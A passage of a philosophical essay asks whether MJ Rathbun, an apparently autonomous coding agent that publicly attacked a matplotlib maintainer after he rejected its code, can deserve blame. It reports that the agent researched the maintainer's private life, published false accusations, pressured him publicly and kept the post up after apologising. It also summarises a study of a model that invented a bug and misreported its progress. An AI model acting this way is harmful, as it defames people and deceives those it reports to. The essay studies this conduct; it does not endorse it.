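Even if an agent were committed to its values, it would have got them from other people. Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argued in 2019 that this is enough to exempt a robot from responsibility. In their view, a responsible agent must be autonomous, and its autonomy depends partly on how it got its values. Engineers give a robot its values, and the robot has no say in them. Hakli and Mäkelä conclude that even a robot with all the capacities of a moral agent would not be responsible for what it did.

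The argument draws on the philosopher Alfred Mele's thought experiment about two colleagues in a philosophy department. Ann works nearly all the time because she values philosophy above everything else. Beth is equally talented but has other interests. Their dean wants more work out of Beth, so he hires brainwashers who give her Ann's values overnight. The next day Beth thinks about her new priorities, approves of them and gets to work. The two women now have the same values, but Mele thinks only Ann is autonomous, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's own ability to assess and change what she cared about.

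MJ Rathbun's character was easier to change than Beth's. Anyone with access to the personality file could do it by typing a sentence.

Gurnee and colleagues describe a clearer case of installing values. They trained a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to answer questions that interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. The example answers drew on a document of principles that Anthropic had written. They did not train the model to behave differently in the tasks themselves. They then put it in the role of an agent that had failed to find a software bug and had made one up, and asked it for a progress report. They scored the reports from 0, for admitting the invention, to 1, for presenting it as real. The training lowered the average score from 0.25 to 0.07. When they suppressed the ethical concepts that the training had added, the average rose to 0.22. The model's behavior had changed because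 of values it was given without being asked whether it wanted them.

Parents do something similar when they ask a small child over and over what would be fair. The child never agreed to this, but as an adult she is responsible for acting on the values she acquired. If engineering exempts a robot but upbringing does not exempt a person, there must be a relevant difference between them. Beth's case differs from upbringing because she already had values and the ability to judge new ones, and the brainwashers overrode both. A newborn has neither, and nor does a model before training, which starts out as random numbers. In this respect, training a model is more like bringing up a child than like brainwashing an adult. Rewriting the personality file of an agent that has been running for months is closer to what the dean did.

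Another of Mele's cases fits a trained model better. In a deterministic universe, the goddess Diana creates a fertilised egg because she knows that the man who develops from it, Ernie, will perform a certain act thirty years later. Ernie grows up in the ordinary way and performs the act for his own reasons. He may seem not to be responsible, because Diana planned it all. If a man with the same genes and surroundings had come about by chance and done the same thing, it is hard to see why he would be more responsible than Ernie.

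Derk Pereboom thinks neither man would be responsible. In his best-known argument, a man called Plum kills someone called White for selfish reasons. Pereboom imagines four versions of the case. In the first, neuroscientists control Plum's reasoning from moment to moment. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life. In the third, his family and community trained him to be selfish. In the fourth, he is an ordinary man in a deterministic world. Pereboom finds no difference between these cases that could make Plum deserve blame in one and not in another, so he concludes that Plum never deserves it. Michael McKenna reasons in the other direction, that since the ordinary Plum seems responsible, the programmed Plum may be too.

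Both conclusions apply to humans as well as machines. If Pereboom is right and determinism is true, neither MJ Rathbun nor its operator deserves blame. On McKenna's view, an agent whose makers chose its values could be responsible if it had the right capacities.

Zacharus Gudmunsen imagines a machine that responds to moral reasons as competently as people do, but only by deferring to what people judge to be right. He argues that such deference may be incompatible with being a responsible moral agent, because the machine's moral judgements would not be its own. If the machine stopped deferring, it might become more autonomous, but its makers could no longer be sure that it responded to moral reasons at all. Responsibility seems to require both autonomy and responsiveness to moral reasons, and these would be hard to combine in such a machine.

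Children defer too, and most adults first learned right and wrong from somebody else. But a girl whose parents taught her to despise their neighbours can get to know the neighbours and decide that her parents were wrong. Owning values seems to depend on being able to criticise and revise them, wherever they came from. MJ Rathbun had little ability to do this. It could edit its personality file, and may have done so, but its underlying model does not learn from its own experience, because a conversation does not alter the model's long-term connections, as Dehaene and Naccache point out. That limitation is a better reason to doubt that MJ Rathbun owned its values than the fact that people supplied them.

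### Punishment

Robert Sparrow's paper "Killer Robots" (2007) is about weapons that select their own targets, but his argument applies equally to an agent that publishes attacks. Sparrow argues that we can hold someone responsible only if we can punish or reward them, and that only a being that can suffer can be punished. He concludes that we cannot hold a machine responsible, because it cannot suffer. Véliz agrees that punishing a robot would be only for show. Locking it in a cell would achieve nothing, because losing freedom punishes only a being that values freedom.

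If Sparrow is right, shutting MJ Rathbun down, as Shambaugh requested, would have protected other people without punishing the agent, much as unplugging a faulty heater protects a house.

The weak point of the argument is its claim that responsibility requires the possibility of punishment. Suppose the man who mocked the choir conductor had died an hour after posting his message. Nobody could punish him, but the conductor would be right to think that he had wronged her. A defender of Sparrow can answer that the man was at least the kind of being that can suffer. People also blame and fine companies, although a company itself feels nothing. But a fine costs the owners money, and Semler notes that companies have conscious members, so the example does not show that anyone could punish a thing with no feelings anywhere in it.

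Whatever the verdict on these cases, the argument does not bear on attributability. The conductor can judge that the message was spiteful without doing anything to its author, and whether the author can suffer is irrelevant to whether he was spiteful. Someone who denies that MJ Rathbun's post expressed spite would need Véliz's further claim that a being without feelings has no values to express. Semler likewise thinks that people who argue from retribution are not talking about moral agency as such.

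Sparrow's argument also allows for some of what accountability involves. An accountable wrongdoer may have to repair the harm, and a machine can take down a post or publish a correction without suffering. Resentment is a harder case, since a resentful person often wants the wrongdoer to feel bad about what they did. If MJ Rathbun cannot feel bad, that wish cannot be fulfilled, but the complaint behind it may still be justified.

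### Which software these arguments exclude

Véliz would exclude even an agent far more intelligent than MJ Rathbun if it felt nothing. But she allows that robots may one day have desires and values of their own if they become sentient, which may require some kind of body. Her argument excludes all software only if no program could ever be conscious, which some philosophers believe because they think consciousness depends on biology. The same is true of Sparrow's argument, because people could punish a machine that could suffer.

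Keshet applies his conclusion only to systems that learn by predicting the next word and generate output by sampling. If he is wrong about intrinsic meaning, even a language model might qualify as morally responsible, provided it stood by what it said from one day to the next and changed its conduct after apologising. Fenoglio excludes all software, however capable, but only as long as human institutions give it no standing.

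Hakli and Mäkelä's argument is the most likely to still apply to future software, because people will presumably go on deciding what values it starts with. It would exempt from blame even a machine that had feelings and meant what it said. But it also seems to exempt Ernie, and most people would want a better reason than Diana's plan to excuse him. If responsibility only requires that an agent be able to revise the values it was given, the argument rules out blaming MJ Rathbun and similar agents, but not an agent whose model kept learning from what it had done.

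## The case that an agent with the right capacities can be blamed

Philosophers who think that software could deserve blame usually care more about what it can do than what it is made of. In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) imagines an extraterrestrial called TJ who speaks English and mixes with people, although scientists cannot work out what goes on inside it. Suppose philosophers agree on the abilities a moral agent needs and find that TJ has them all, but a scan then shows that its brain is made of gummy worms. A functionalist about moral agency, such as Semler, would still consider TJ a moral agent, provided the gummy worms do what brain cells do in us.

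Under functionalism, software can be a candidate for moral responsibility, but it still needs the right abilities. Semler doubts that any system had them when she finished her thesis in January 2025. She argues that language models show very little moral competence and cannot act intentionally because they have no mental states. Other philosophers who share her general approach require less of an agent, or think that machines can already do more.

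### Moral agents without minds

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders set a low bar for agency in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They count something as an agent if it changes in response to its surroundings, can also change without an outside prompt, and can alter the rules by which it changes. They judge such an agent morally by setting a limit on some observable features of its conduct. The agent is good if all its actions stay within the limit and evil if any exceeds it.

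Suppose a debt-collection program is allowed to call each debtor at most twice a day. If it calls someone a third time that day, it is evil in this sense, even if a faulty clock caused the call. MJ Rathbun would also be evil under any sensible limit on publishing personal attacks. It seems to meet the conditions for agency, since it reacted to comments, could start work on a timer, and could edit its own personality file.

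Floridi and Sanders's test does not consider excuses, such as the faulty clock that would excuse a human debt collector. They wanted to discuss the good and evil that software does without first finding out whether it has free will or mental states, so an agent can be evil in their sense without being responsible. Animals and organisations can also be moral agents under the test.

Even this modest status depends on how one describes the system. A program may seem to its user to adapt, while its designer can see that it follows a fixed table of instructions. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* uses this difference to argue, against Floridi and Sanders, that an agent that cannot modify its table is not a moral agent and that its designer bears full responsibility for its behaviour. MJ Rathbun is hard to classify by this test because it could rewrite its personality file but not the language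 model that interpreted the file.

### Quality of will in a machine

Altehenger and colleagues think it can be fitting to judge a machine ruthless or selfish and to disapprove of it, though they do not claim that anyone should resent or punish it.

Their main example is Travis, a taxi driver who cares only about profit. One night he finds a man lying in a long, narrow lane. Travis cannot get round him, and turning back would take time. His passengers are deep in conversation and nobody else is watching, so he drives over the man. Tesber is a self-driving taxi with the same goal. It detects a man in the same position, calculates that nobody will know, and drives over him.

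Travis is clearly ruthless. One might object that Tesber is not, because a machine can be "indifferent" to a man's life only in the way the weather can. Altehenger and colleagues answer this objection with the account of caring in Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder's *In Praise of Desire* (2014).

On that account, to care about something is to have an intrinsic desire for it, one that does not depend on a more basic desire. An agent is blameworthy for an act if the explanation for it is an intrinsic desire for something wrong or bad, or the lack of an intrinsic desire for something right or good. The explanation must also make sense of the act as a way of getting what the agent wants. A desire to tell the truth, relieve suffering or avoid killing is a partial good will, even if the agent does not desire everything morality asks. If utilitarianism were true, desiring everything morality asks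 would mean desiring to maximise happiness, which few people do.

So Tesber is blameworthy if it has desires, has no desire to avoid killing, and did what it did because it lacked that desire. The example stipulates that profit is all Tesber wants on the road, which meets the second condition, but the other two need an argument.

Whether a machine can have desires depends on what a desire is. Many philosophers think that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about, and Tesber is disposed to do whatever it calculates will make money. Others think a desire is an inner state whose function is to cause such behaviour. Evolution and learning give animals such states, and designers could give them to a machine.

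Arpaly and Schroeder connect desire with learning from rewards. Suppose Louis is dancing with Ella. She steps forward, he steps back, and she smiles. Seeing her smile makes his brain more likely to release a signal that strengthens the link between her step and his, so he is more likely to step back the next time she steps forward. Because smiles affect his learning this way, on their view he counts as wanting people to smile at him. Some programs learn to play computer games by a similar process, and Altehenger and colleagues suppose that Tesber learns from profit as Louis learns from smiles.

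The view least favourable to machines is that desires are dispositions to feel pleasure or displeasure. Altehenger and colleagues argue that nobody yet knows which physical or functional properties feelings depend on, so even this view does not rule out a machine with desires.

It is harder to say how the lack of a desire can explain anything. A lack of rain can explain why crops failed, but aliens' failure to give every creature eternal life cannot, even though that gift would also have saved the crops. Arpaly and Schroeder answer that an absence explains an outcome only if the missing thing would have made a difference in a nearby possible world, roughly a situation that could easily have come about. It could easily have rained. Tesber's programmers could just as easily have given it a desire to avoid killing, or Tesber could have learned one, and then it would have stopped.

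Altehenger and colleagues use the same condition to avoid blaming dogs and toddlers. A dog that bites the postman also has no desire to respect him, but its biology prevents it from acquiring such a sophisticated desire, so there is no nearby possible world in which it has one. They add that if they are wrong about this, it would not be so bad to conclude that dogs and toddlers are open to this mild kind of blame.

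But their way of excusing the dog has a strange result if vets discover a pill that makes dogs care about postmen. A dog that has not had the pill could then easily have had the desire, so its bite becomes blameworthy, although nothing about the dog has changed. It would be more natural to blame the owner for not giving it the pill. Similarly, whether an engineer could easily have improved Tesber seems to bear more on the engineer's responsibility than on Tesber's.

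Altehenger and colleagues answer Hakli and Mäkelä's objection about installed values more successfully. If Travis became ruthless because of a terrible childhood, or because neuroscientists interfered with his brain, it might be unfair to punish him, but he is still ruthless. Likewise, if machines can be ruthless at all, a machine that an engineer made ruthless is still ruthless. The objection therefore has much less force against attributability than against accountability.

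They reject Véliz's view that an agent must be sentient to have desires or a quality of will, but do not answer it in detail. They point out that anyone who finds their conclusion absurd must reject either an established account of blame or widely held theories of desire, since the conclusion follows from the two together. That is fair, but some readers will happily reject the account of blame.

MJ Rathbun is also very different from Tesber. On Arpaly and Schroeder's theory of desire, only a system that learns from rewards can have intrinsic desires. An agent's language model normally doesn't learn while the agent is running, even if its developers used rewards to train it, so MJ Rathbun may have had no intrinsic desires when it wrote the post. If it had none, no desire could make sense of the act, and MJ Rathbun would not be blameworthy on their account.

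The other functionalist theories are more favourable. Training can leave a model with lasting tendencies, and a lasting tendency to do whatever will get its code accepted might count as a desire. MJ Rathbun even has a stronger case than Tesber. Some functionalists might say that a taxi has no real beliefs because its representations play no part in producing speech, but this objection doesn't apply to an agent that writes blog posts.

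### The comparison with companies

People already hold companies responsible, even though a company has no brain of its own. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) argues that if companies can be responsible, some AI systems might be too.

List defines an intentional agent as something that represents how the world is and how it would like the world to be, and can act on both. For example, a woman who wants tea and believes there is some in the kitchen goes there to get it. Companies, courts and states also meet these conditions, and List thinks this is more than a figure of speech, because economists cannot explain what firms do without treating them as having goals and beliefs. We believe in gravity because our best theories need it, and he thinks we have the same provisional reason to believe in group agents.

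A group can also reach a conclusion that none of its members holds. Suppose a charity will close its swimming pool if and only if the pool is losing money, the repairs are too expensive, and there is another pool nearby. Each of the three trustees doubts a different one of these claims, so each thinks the pool should stay open. But if they vote on the claims separately, every claim passes by two votes to one, and the charity is committed to closing the pool. List uses formal results about such cases to show that a group's attitudes are not simply copies of its members' attitudes.

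List thinks the responsibility of a group's members can fall short of the harm the group causes. When the passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise sank in 1987, almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found that the company was careless at every level, but no individual was found legally responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. Treating the company itself as responsible would have helped to fill the gap. List tentatively argues that holding an AI system responsible could fill a similar gap, if the system were a moral agent as well as an intentional one. It would need to make moral judgements and act on them, and to have the relevant knowledge and control.

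Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, had already argued against earlier versions of the comparison between companies and AI. Their main objection is that a company consists of people and can act only through them. A racist organisation will change if everyone in it gives up racism, but a racist lending system will go on approving and refusing the same loans even if its programmer gives up racism.

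This difference matters because the usual reasons for blaming a company have to do with the people in it. Fining a company gives its shareholders a reason to watch the managers, but an AI agent has no shareholders inside it. Bhargava and Velasquez also deny that somebody must be responsible whenever a disaster happens, since it may be that nobody was to blame. List could reply that the ferry disaster, unlike an earthquake, resulted from an agent's behavior, but this only gives us a reason to ask whether the agent was responsible.

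Bhargava and Velasquez think AI systems are, in one respect, better candidates for blame than companies. They argue that a company nearly always has an excuse because it cannot refuse to do what its members make it do, like someone whose brain a neuroscientist has altered so that he has to commit a crime. An AI agent that acts without people does not have this excuse. They conclude that anyone who wants to blame an AI agent should argue for this directly, but they leave open whether the argument would succeed.

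List accepts that people make up a company but only design an AI system and set it going. He thinks this makes the AI system more of an agent in its own right. Similarly, parents shape their children but are not normally held responsible for what those children do as adults.

However, a company can rely on its people for moral understanding. When a ferry company apologises, someone there can understand what the families have lost and press the directors to mean the apology. MJ Rathbun had no such person inside it. The comparison with companies shows that a responsible agent might not need a single brain of its own, but companies are not examples of agents that understand right and wrong without people in them.

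### Reading the attack step by step

We know what Tesber wants because it is part of the example, but we have to infer what MJ Rathbun wants from what the agent did. It helps to compare the agent with a person who did similar things.

Suppose a retired carpenter offers to build a bench for a village school. The teacher thanks him but explains that the children will build it as their first woodwork project. He becomes convinced that she turned him down because of his age. He learns that she once built a bench herself, and he thinks his would have been better. He searches the internet for details of her life. Then he writes a notice that accuses her of prejudice, guesses at her insecurities and includes some things he made up, and pins it to the school gate with her name at the top.

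The agent showed no sign of ill will when it offered the code. It picked a task that the maintainers were keeping for beginners and broke their rule about human involvement. This may have been careless, but we would readily excuse a person who had not seen the rule.

If MJ Rathbun believed anything here, it believed that Shambaugh had wronged it by discriminating against it. The carpenter's belief was unreasonable because the teacher had told him her real reason. Shambaugh had also given a reason, but the agent's reading was a little less far-fetched than the carpenter's, since Shambaugh did reject it for not being human. However, treating two applicants differently is wrong only if it is unfair, and it is fair to reserve a learning exercise for the people it is meant to teach. The agent was therefore mistaken, but this kind of mistake is not ill will.

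**Researching the maintainer.** Someone who suspected a double standard might reasonably look at which changes the project had accepted before. The agent's inference from those changes was poor because it compared the speed gains and ignored the reason for the rejection, but the evidence was relevant to its complaint. The agent also searched for personal information about Shambaugh, and nothing about his life could show that the code deserved a second look. If the carpenter did this, we would suspect that he was no longer trying to understand the rejection and wanted something to use against the person who had rejected his work.

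A person who invents details about someone and presents them as fact is either lying or indifferent to the truth. The agent MJ Rathbun wrote false things about the man it attacked, but it may have been neither. It also recorded the wrong number of its own code changes in its log, which gained it nothing, so it may have made mistakes about the man without having any attitude towards him. But a person who knows that his memory is bad should check before accusing anyone in public. Whether the false claims show indifference therefore depends partly on whether the agent could recognise how unreliable it was.

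Publishing the post and linking to it is the best evidence of ill will. MJ Rathbun could have complained about the decision without putting Shambaugh's name in the title. It named him, posted the link where his colleagues would see it, and described the result as a permanent public record. But it may have pressured him only to get the project to accept its code. Travis does not want the man in the road to die, but he does not let concern for the man's life stop him. If MJ Rathbun was like Travis, the post showed indifference. It showed ill will only if the agent meant, at least in part, to hurt Shambaugh, and the phrase "Fight back" in the log is some evidence that it did.

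The agent deleted its comment, which had a broken link, and reposted it with a working one. We might hold a similar repost against the carpenter, because taking the notice down would have given him time to reconsider. In MJ Rathbun's case, it probably shows only the persistence with which the agent had dealt with the failed tests.

If the carpenter had apologised but left the post up, that would suggest indifference. The agent did the same, perhaps because it failed to connect its apology with the post still online. That would be a serious defect in anything that can publish, but it would not show what the agent felt about Shambaugh.

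The hostile language in MJ Rathbun's log is weaker evidence of a hostile motive than it looks. In a story by Bhargava and Velasquez, a Mafia boss plans to kill his rival at a wedding, but before he can act, the toddler in his arms picks up a gun, thinking it is a toy, and shoots the rival dead. The boss wanted this death, but he did not murder his rival, because his wish did not cause it. Bhargava and Velasquez use the story to show that a company's bad intentions do not make it responsible for every outcome that matches them. Similarly, a model can describe a post as a counterattack because that description fits the text in front of it, even if no hostility led to the post.

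If the carpenter sincerely believed he had suffered discrimination, that would excuse some of what he did. If he had been right, he could fairly have complained in public. But even a real victim should not make things up about the person responsible or speculate about her private fears. Likewise, if the agent truly believed that Shambaugh had treated it unfairly, its protest would be easier to forgive, but the worst parts of the post would not.

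### What follows for blame

The case for blame is strongest under attributability, and it supports calling the agent callous more than calling it spiteful. If the agent had cared enough about Shambaugh, or about the truth, it would not have published the post, and somebody could probably have made it care that much. Its personality file included an instruction not to be an asshole, but that does not show that it cared. So if MJ Rathbun had desires and these explain the post, Altehenger and colleagues' account implies that it was blameworthy in this sense.

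Wilby's *Sinful AI* (2023) reaches almost the opposite conclusion. It suggests that an AI system that can be sensitive to harm and deliberate about means, but has no ends of its own, could be answerable and accountable for its acts even if they were not attributable to it. Wilby counts an act as attributable only if it reflects a being's deeply held cares and commitments. That standard is harder for MJ Rathbun to meet than the one set by Altehenger and colleagues, who require only an intrinsic desire, even if an engineer put it there. But Wilby assumes the system is sensitive to harm, and a post like this one is a reason to doubt that MJ Rathbun was.

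The agent is answerable only if it made some judgement about what it had reason to do. It did produce reasons, since the whole post is an attempt to justify a complaint. The carpenter produced reasons too, and the teacher could fairly ask him why he thought they justified making things up. MJ Rathbun would very likely reply to the same question, but its reply might be new text unconnected to whatever had led to the post. Wilby adds that an answerable act comes from a choice that took relevant alternatives into account. The agent listed an appeal to the other maintainers in its log as a possible later step, so it could at least describe a milder course. Whether it considered one before publishing is unknown.

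Accountability requires still more. The teacher can resent the carpenter and demand that he take down the notice, even though he made an honest mistake, because he is capable of seeing that he misjudged her. MJ Rathbun apologised after people criticised it, which might suggest that it could also see its mistake. But the operator says he told it to act more professionally after the criticism, and an agent can follow that instruction without understanding what it did wrong. Altehenger and colleagues do not claim that such an agent is accountable, and they reject Smith's unified account of blame, partly because combining it with their own account would have implausible results.

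Several missing facts could change these verdicts. The operator switched between models and has not said which one wrote the post, so outsiders cannot examine how its developer trained it. It is also unknown how often the same agent would have attacked in the same situation. A model's output is usually partly random, so the post could have been a rare result or almost inevitable. The post would be poor evidence of any lasting indifference to people if ninety-nine runs out of a hundred ended in a polite request for another review, and much better evidence if nearly all of them ended in an attack.

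We can only imagine what the carpenter would have done if he had cared a little more about the teacher, but people could come close to finding out what an AI agent would have done under different conditions. They could restore the agent to the moment before it wrote the post, explain why the maintainers reserve some tasks for beginners, and see whether it still attacked. They could then remove "Don't stand down" from its personality file and try again. Doing this for MJ Rathbun would require the original model, the agent's files from that day, and the full text that the software sent to the model. Of these, the operator has published only a version of the personality file.

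## Whether blaming an agent does any good

We may never find out whether MJ Rathbun deserved blame, but Shambaugh and his colleagues had to respond to the agent anyway. Some philosophers think people can decide whether to blame a machine without first settling what it is like inside. They treat blame as a practice with useful effects, and ask how many of those effects it can still have when the target is a machine.

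Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, conclude that blaming AI systems can serve enough of the purposes of blame to be worthwhile. They count many responses to a wrong as blame, including shouting, silent resentment and calmly unfriending someone online. They think we have some reason to blame AI systems that pursue goals based on how they represent the world, but that other reasons may outweigh it.

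### The functions of blame

Many people think blame gives wrongdoers what they deserve. Altehenger and Menges doubt that this function is valuable, since they see nothing good in itself about harming the guilty. They also doubt, as Sparrow does, that a machine can suffer the harm retribution requires. Even if a machine has desires, blame might not frustrate them, since it could want to win a game without wanting to avoid criticism. Blame probably couldn't hurt MJ Rathbun, so it probably couldn't serve as retribution.

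Blame can also improve future behaviour if the target recognises it and adjusts, even without understanding what it did wrong. Speeding fines, for example, slow down drivers who only want to avoid the fine. A machine could pass complaints to a human supervisor, who would change its priorities if the complaints were fair, or it could learn from blame by itself after training on many examples. Altehenger and Menges expect machines to be better at this than people in some ways. People often fail to change when they know they should, or respond to criticism by blaming the critic. A well-programmed AI, they say, would do neither. MJ Rathbun, however, blamed Shambaugh just for closing its request.

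An OpenClaw agent can also respond to blame more simply, by writing itself a note that the software will show to the model next time. Such a note could make the agent's behavior better or worse. The lessons MJ Rathbun recorded after its attack included "Fight back".

Blame can start a conversation about whether an act was wrong. When a woman blames a friend for a cruel joke, the friend can explain herself, learn how the joke came across and ask for forgiveness, all of which requires her to understand the complaint. Altehenger and Menges doubt that existing AI systems, including chatbots such as ChatGPT, can take part in such an exchange. They argue that chatbots cannot explain how they reached their decisions and that it is unclear whether anyone could forgive them. But a conversation about a wrongdoer can be valuable even if the wrongdoer takes no part. For example, we still learn something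 about how to act by discussing what American slaveholders did, although they are dead.

Matplotlib's maintainers could likewise discuss MJ Rathbun's post without the agent taking part. But a slaveholder could have understood a complaint against him while he was alive, which is one reason it makes sense to say he should have acted differently. If MJ Rathbun could never have understood a complaint, people can still discuss why nobody should publish such a post, but it is less clear that they are blaming the agent.

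Protest raises the same difficulty. Blaming someone can be a form of protest, a way to put on record that he had no right to treat a person as he did. The philosopher Matt Talbert thinks such protest is largely for the protester and fellow sufferers, so the wrongdoer need not understand it or even hear it. People can protest against a dictator who will never know. Altehenger and Menges argue that people can also protest against a self-driving car that puts a quick journey before the safety of pedestrians. But the car, unlike the dictator, could not understand the protest.

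Even so, protest had an obvious use in Shambaugh's case. The agent had publicly called him prejudiced, and many of the comments he saw took its side. Whether or not the agent understood, Shambaugh needed to tell readers that the accusation was unfair and that nobody should treat a volunteer this way.

Blame also signals what the blamer cares about. If a man tells a racist joke at work and a colleague objects angrily, she shows the target of the joke that she is on his side, and shows everyone else which rules she will defend. David Shoemaker and Manuel Vargas, who developed this idea, point out that people often blame someone who isn't there, so the person blamed doesn't have to receive the signal, let alone understand it.

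Readers sent Shambaugh many such signals in the comments on his blog. One commenter under his second post told him that he was fighting with software and that "There is NO ONE THERE". Another answered that this was the point, because the damage can be real even if nobody is behind the computer. The second commenter didn't need to blame the software to take Shambaugh's side, and instead criticised the people who let it loose.

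The philosopher Tim Scanlon sees blame as a way of adjusting a relationship after somebody has damaged it. Altehenger and Menges illustrate this with Stevens, the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*. If Stevens grew careless about the staff plan, his employer might give the job to someone else. If software drew up the plan but began searching for bargains online instead, the household would similarly stop relying on it. People also adjust their relationships with charities that misuse donations and with pets that bite. To be blamed in this sense, the other party only has to make decisions and usually meet the standards of the relationship, which does not require much understanding.

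Treating an agent differently after it does wrong is hard to distinguish from ordinary caution. A cook who stops using an unreliable oven has changed how she treats it without blaming it. An oven makes no decisions, but a household would replace unreliable software for the same reason. Matplotlib later barred all bots and agents from interacting with the project, including many that had never attacked anyone, so the ban was more like a safety rule than a judgement on MJ Rathbun.

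### Useful blame and deserved blame

Blame can be useful even when its target doesn't deserve it. A family might keep the peace at dinner, for example, by agreeing to blame the oven for a burnt pie. Altehenger and Menges think blame is fully appropriate only if the target is morally responsible. But even supposing, for the sake of argument, that no AI system ever will be, they think people might have good reason to blame one. The usual moral objection to blaming the innocent is that it hurts them unfairly, but blame probably can't hurt a machine.

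But undeserved blame can also be wrong because it implies something false. Suppose a teacher blames an imaginary pupil for a broken window to protect the real ones. No child suffers, but the class now believes something false about who broke it. Similarly, someone who blames MJ Rathbun implies that it did wrong in a way that calls for blame, which may be false even if nobody suffers.

Blame may also be less useful when people choose it for its usefulness. Altehenger and Menges say that blame is a good signal because it is nearly automatic and therefore hard to fake. If people decided to blame machines because it served a purpose, their blame would no longer be automatic, and observers would learn less from it. The signalling function therefore gives us much more reason to value the anger people already feel towards a machine than to start blaming machines that don't make us angry.

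### Proposals for holding machines responsible

The philosophers Dane Gogoshin and Daniel Tigard have each suggested that ordinary responsibility requires less than the usual theories assume, and that some machines might meet this lower standard.

In *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, Gogoshin (2021) starts from what people actually require of one another. She argues that praise and blame reflect and encourage only a limited kind of moral agency, and that some robots are capable of it. If engineers could build a robot that followed moral rules, it could be responsible enough to belong to the moral community even without consciousness or empathy. Other ways of holding it to account could make up for these deficits, and she thinks we should also have them for people with the same deficits.

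Her proposal fits many everyday cases. A new employee who is polite to customers only because her manager is watching still counts as responsible for how she treats them. But MJ Rathbun was not a rule-abiding robot, since it had broken matplotlib's rules before it attacked anyone. People who break rules can still be responsible because they are generally able to follow them, but nobody knows how reliably MJ Rathbun could follow rules.

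Tigard denies that machines create responsibility gaps. According to Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Tigard argues that if we can trace the harm to a human being, we can hold that person responsible. If we can't, and the machine is not a suitable target either, he thinks it was a mistake to demand that somebody be responsible. More controversially, Tigard suggests that some kinds of responsibility may suit some machines.

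According to *Find the Gap*, he also thinks we should look for creative ways to make such systems more answerable to the people they affect, while accepting that a machine cannot answer for itself as a moral agent. A recorder like the one on an aircraft would help by storing the steps that led to each decision. Whether or not the agent deserved blame, Shambaugh could have learned from such a recording whether anyone told the agent to look into his life. But the recording would only give him information, and someone who asks a person to answer for an insult also wants her to reconsider whether it was justified.

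### The agent's apology

Shambaugh's reply to the attack served several functions of blame. He wrote on the pull request that people and AI agents were still working out how to deal with each other, and he told the agent, "I will extend you grace and I hope you do the same." He explained that projects have to consider trust, the burden on reviewers and the health of the community as well as speed. He called a public accusation of prejudice "a wholly inappropriate response" to a closed request and said that the agent should have first asked for an explanation. He added that personal attacks like these would normally lead to an immediate ban, but that he wanted to wait and see how the situation developed.

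Shambaugh addressed all of this to the agent, but he also wrote that whoever deployed an agent is responsible for its conduct. He had therefore protested, opened a conversation and left room to repair the relationship without claiming that the agent itself deserved blame. He didn't know whether a person had written or ordered the post, so he needed a reply that would make sense to a human reader too. This helps explain why he offered grace, which may seem odd to offer a machine because forgiveness, like resentment, is a reactive attitude.

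Soon after the attack, the agent published an apology. Hoodline (2026), a local news site, reported that the agent admitted its response had "crossed a line". Several things could have prompted the apology. People had criticised the agent in the pull request, and its operator says he told it to act more professionally after it reported the bad reception. Language models also learn from many examples of people apologising when others are angry with them, so an apology is a likely thing for one to write after a page of criticism. More than one of these may have contributed, and the agent's logs would be needed to tell how much each did.

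Criticism evidently changed what the agent wrote, but apparently didn't lead it to take the attack down. Pixel Envy's *An Ars Technica Reporter Blamed A.I. Tools for Fabricating Quotes* reports that the agent deleted its post before apologising, though the writer doubted the whole story. The claim about the deletion seems to be wrong, because Hoodline found the apology and the related posts still online, and Shambaugh also says that the attack stayed up. The confusion may come from a comment that the agent deleted and reposted to fix a broken link. That episode also shows that the agent could remove what it had published, yet it left the attack up after apologising for it.

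Ryan Chibana objected that an agent apologising for itself is a closed loop. When a waiter apologises for spilling soup, the customer can ask him to pay for the cleaning, and the manager can check that he does. MJ Rathbun wrote the attack, the judgement that it had gone too far, and the apology, and nobody made sure that anything followed. The loop was not entirely closed, because the criticism came from outside and seems to have had an effect. But only the operator could have held the agent to what it had said, and he didn't.

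The agent's later conduct does not show much improvement either. Willison wrote that after the apology it appeared to be "still running riot" across open-source projects. Nobody has reported a second personal attack, but that is weak evidence that the agent learned anything, because it had published only one before the apology and ran for less than a week afterward. Better evidence would be how it responded to the next maintainer who rejected its code for the same reason.

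### Ars Technica's apology

While the agent was still running, Shambaugh received another apology, which he has cited as an example of accountability working. It came from Ars Technica, for the invented quotations in its story about the attack. The site took the story down on 13 February, the day it was published. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports the responses of Ken Fisher, the editor-in-chief, and Benj Edwards, who co-wrote the story. Fisher published a note calling the quotations "a serious failure of our standards". He wrote that a review of recent work had found no other cases, and he apologised to readers and to Shambaugh. Edwards took responsibility for the quotations. He said he had been ill and in a hurry, and had mistaken ChatGPT's paraphrase of Shambaugh's blog for the original. Ars Technica later dismissed him,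 according to Daring Fireball's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Benj Edwards* (2026), which quotes a report by Futurism.

Ars Technica's apology was better than the agent's mostly for reasons that had little to do with feeling. Ars Technica withdrew the false statements, explained how they had come about and looked for others like them. MJ Rathbun could have withdrawn its own statements with the tools it had, and could at least have attempted the other two steps. The larger difference is that people outside Ars Technica had some power over what it did after apologising, because it had readers it didn't want to lose, a written policy it had broken, and an editor whom Shambaugh and other journalists could name.

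Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, argues that blame often fails to deliver the benefits its defenders claim. It can teach people to care more about avoiding criticism than about avoiding harm, and they may hide their mistakes or shift the blame to others. She cites the philosopher Bruce Waller's example of Toyota, which once punished assembly workers so severely for errors that they covered up small faults until these became large ones. Toyota later treated finding a fault as a contribution and looked for causes in the whole process, and the quality of its cars greatly improved. Waller gives a similar example from air traffic control.

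If Gogoshin is right, Ars Technica should have been at least as interested in why nobody checked the quotations against Shambaugh's blog before publication as in who was to blame. Dismissing one reporter doesn't explain that, and it may discourage other reporters from admitting mistakes. But Gogoshin doesn't show that blame and investigation always conflict, and Ars Technica's public apology did some good before anyone lost a job.

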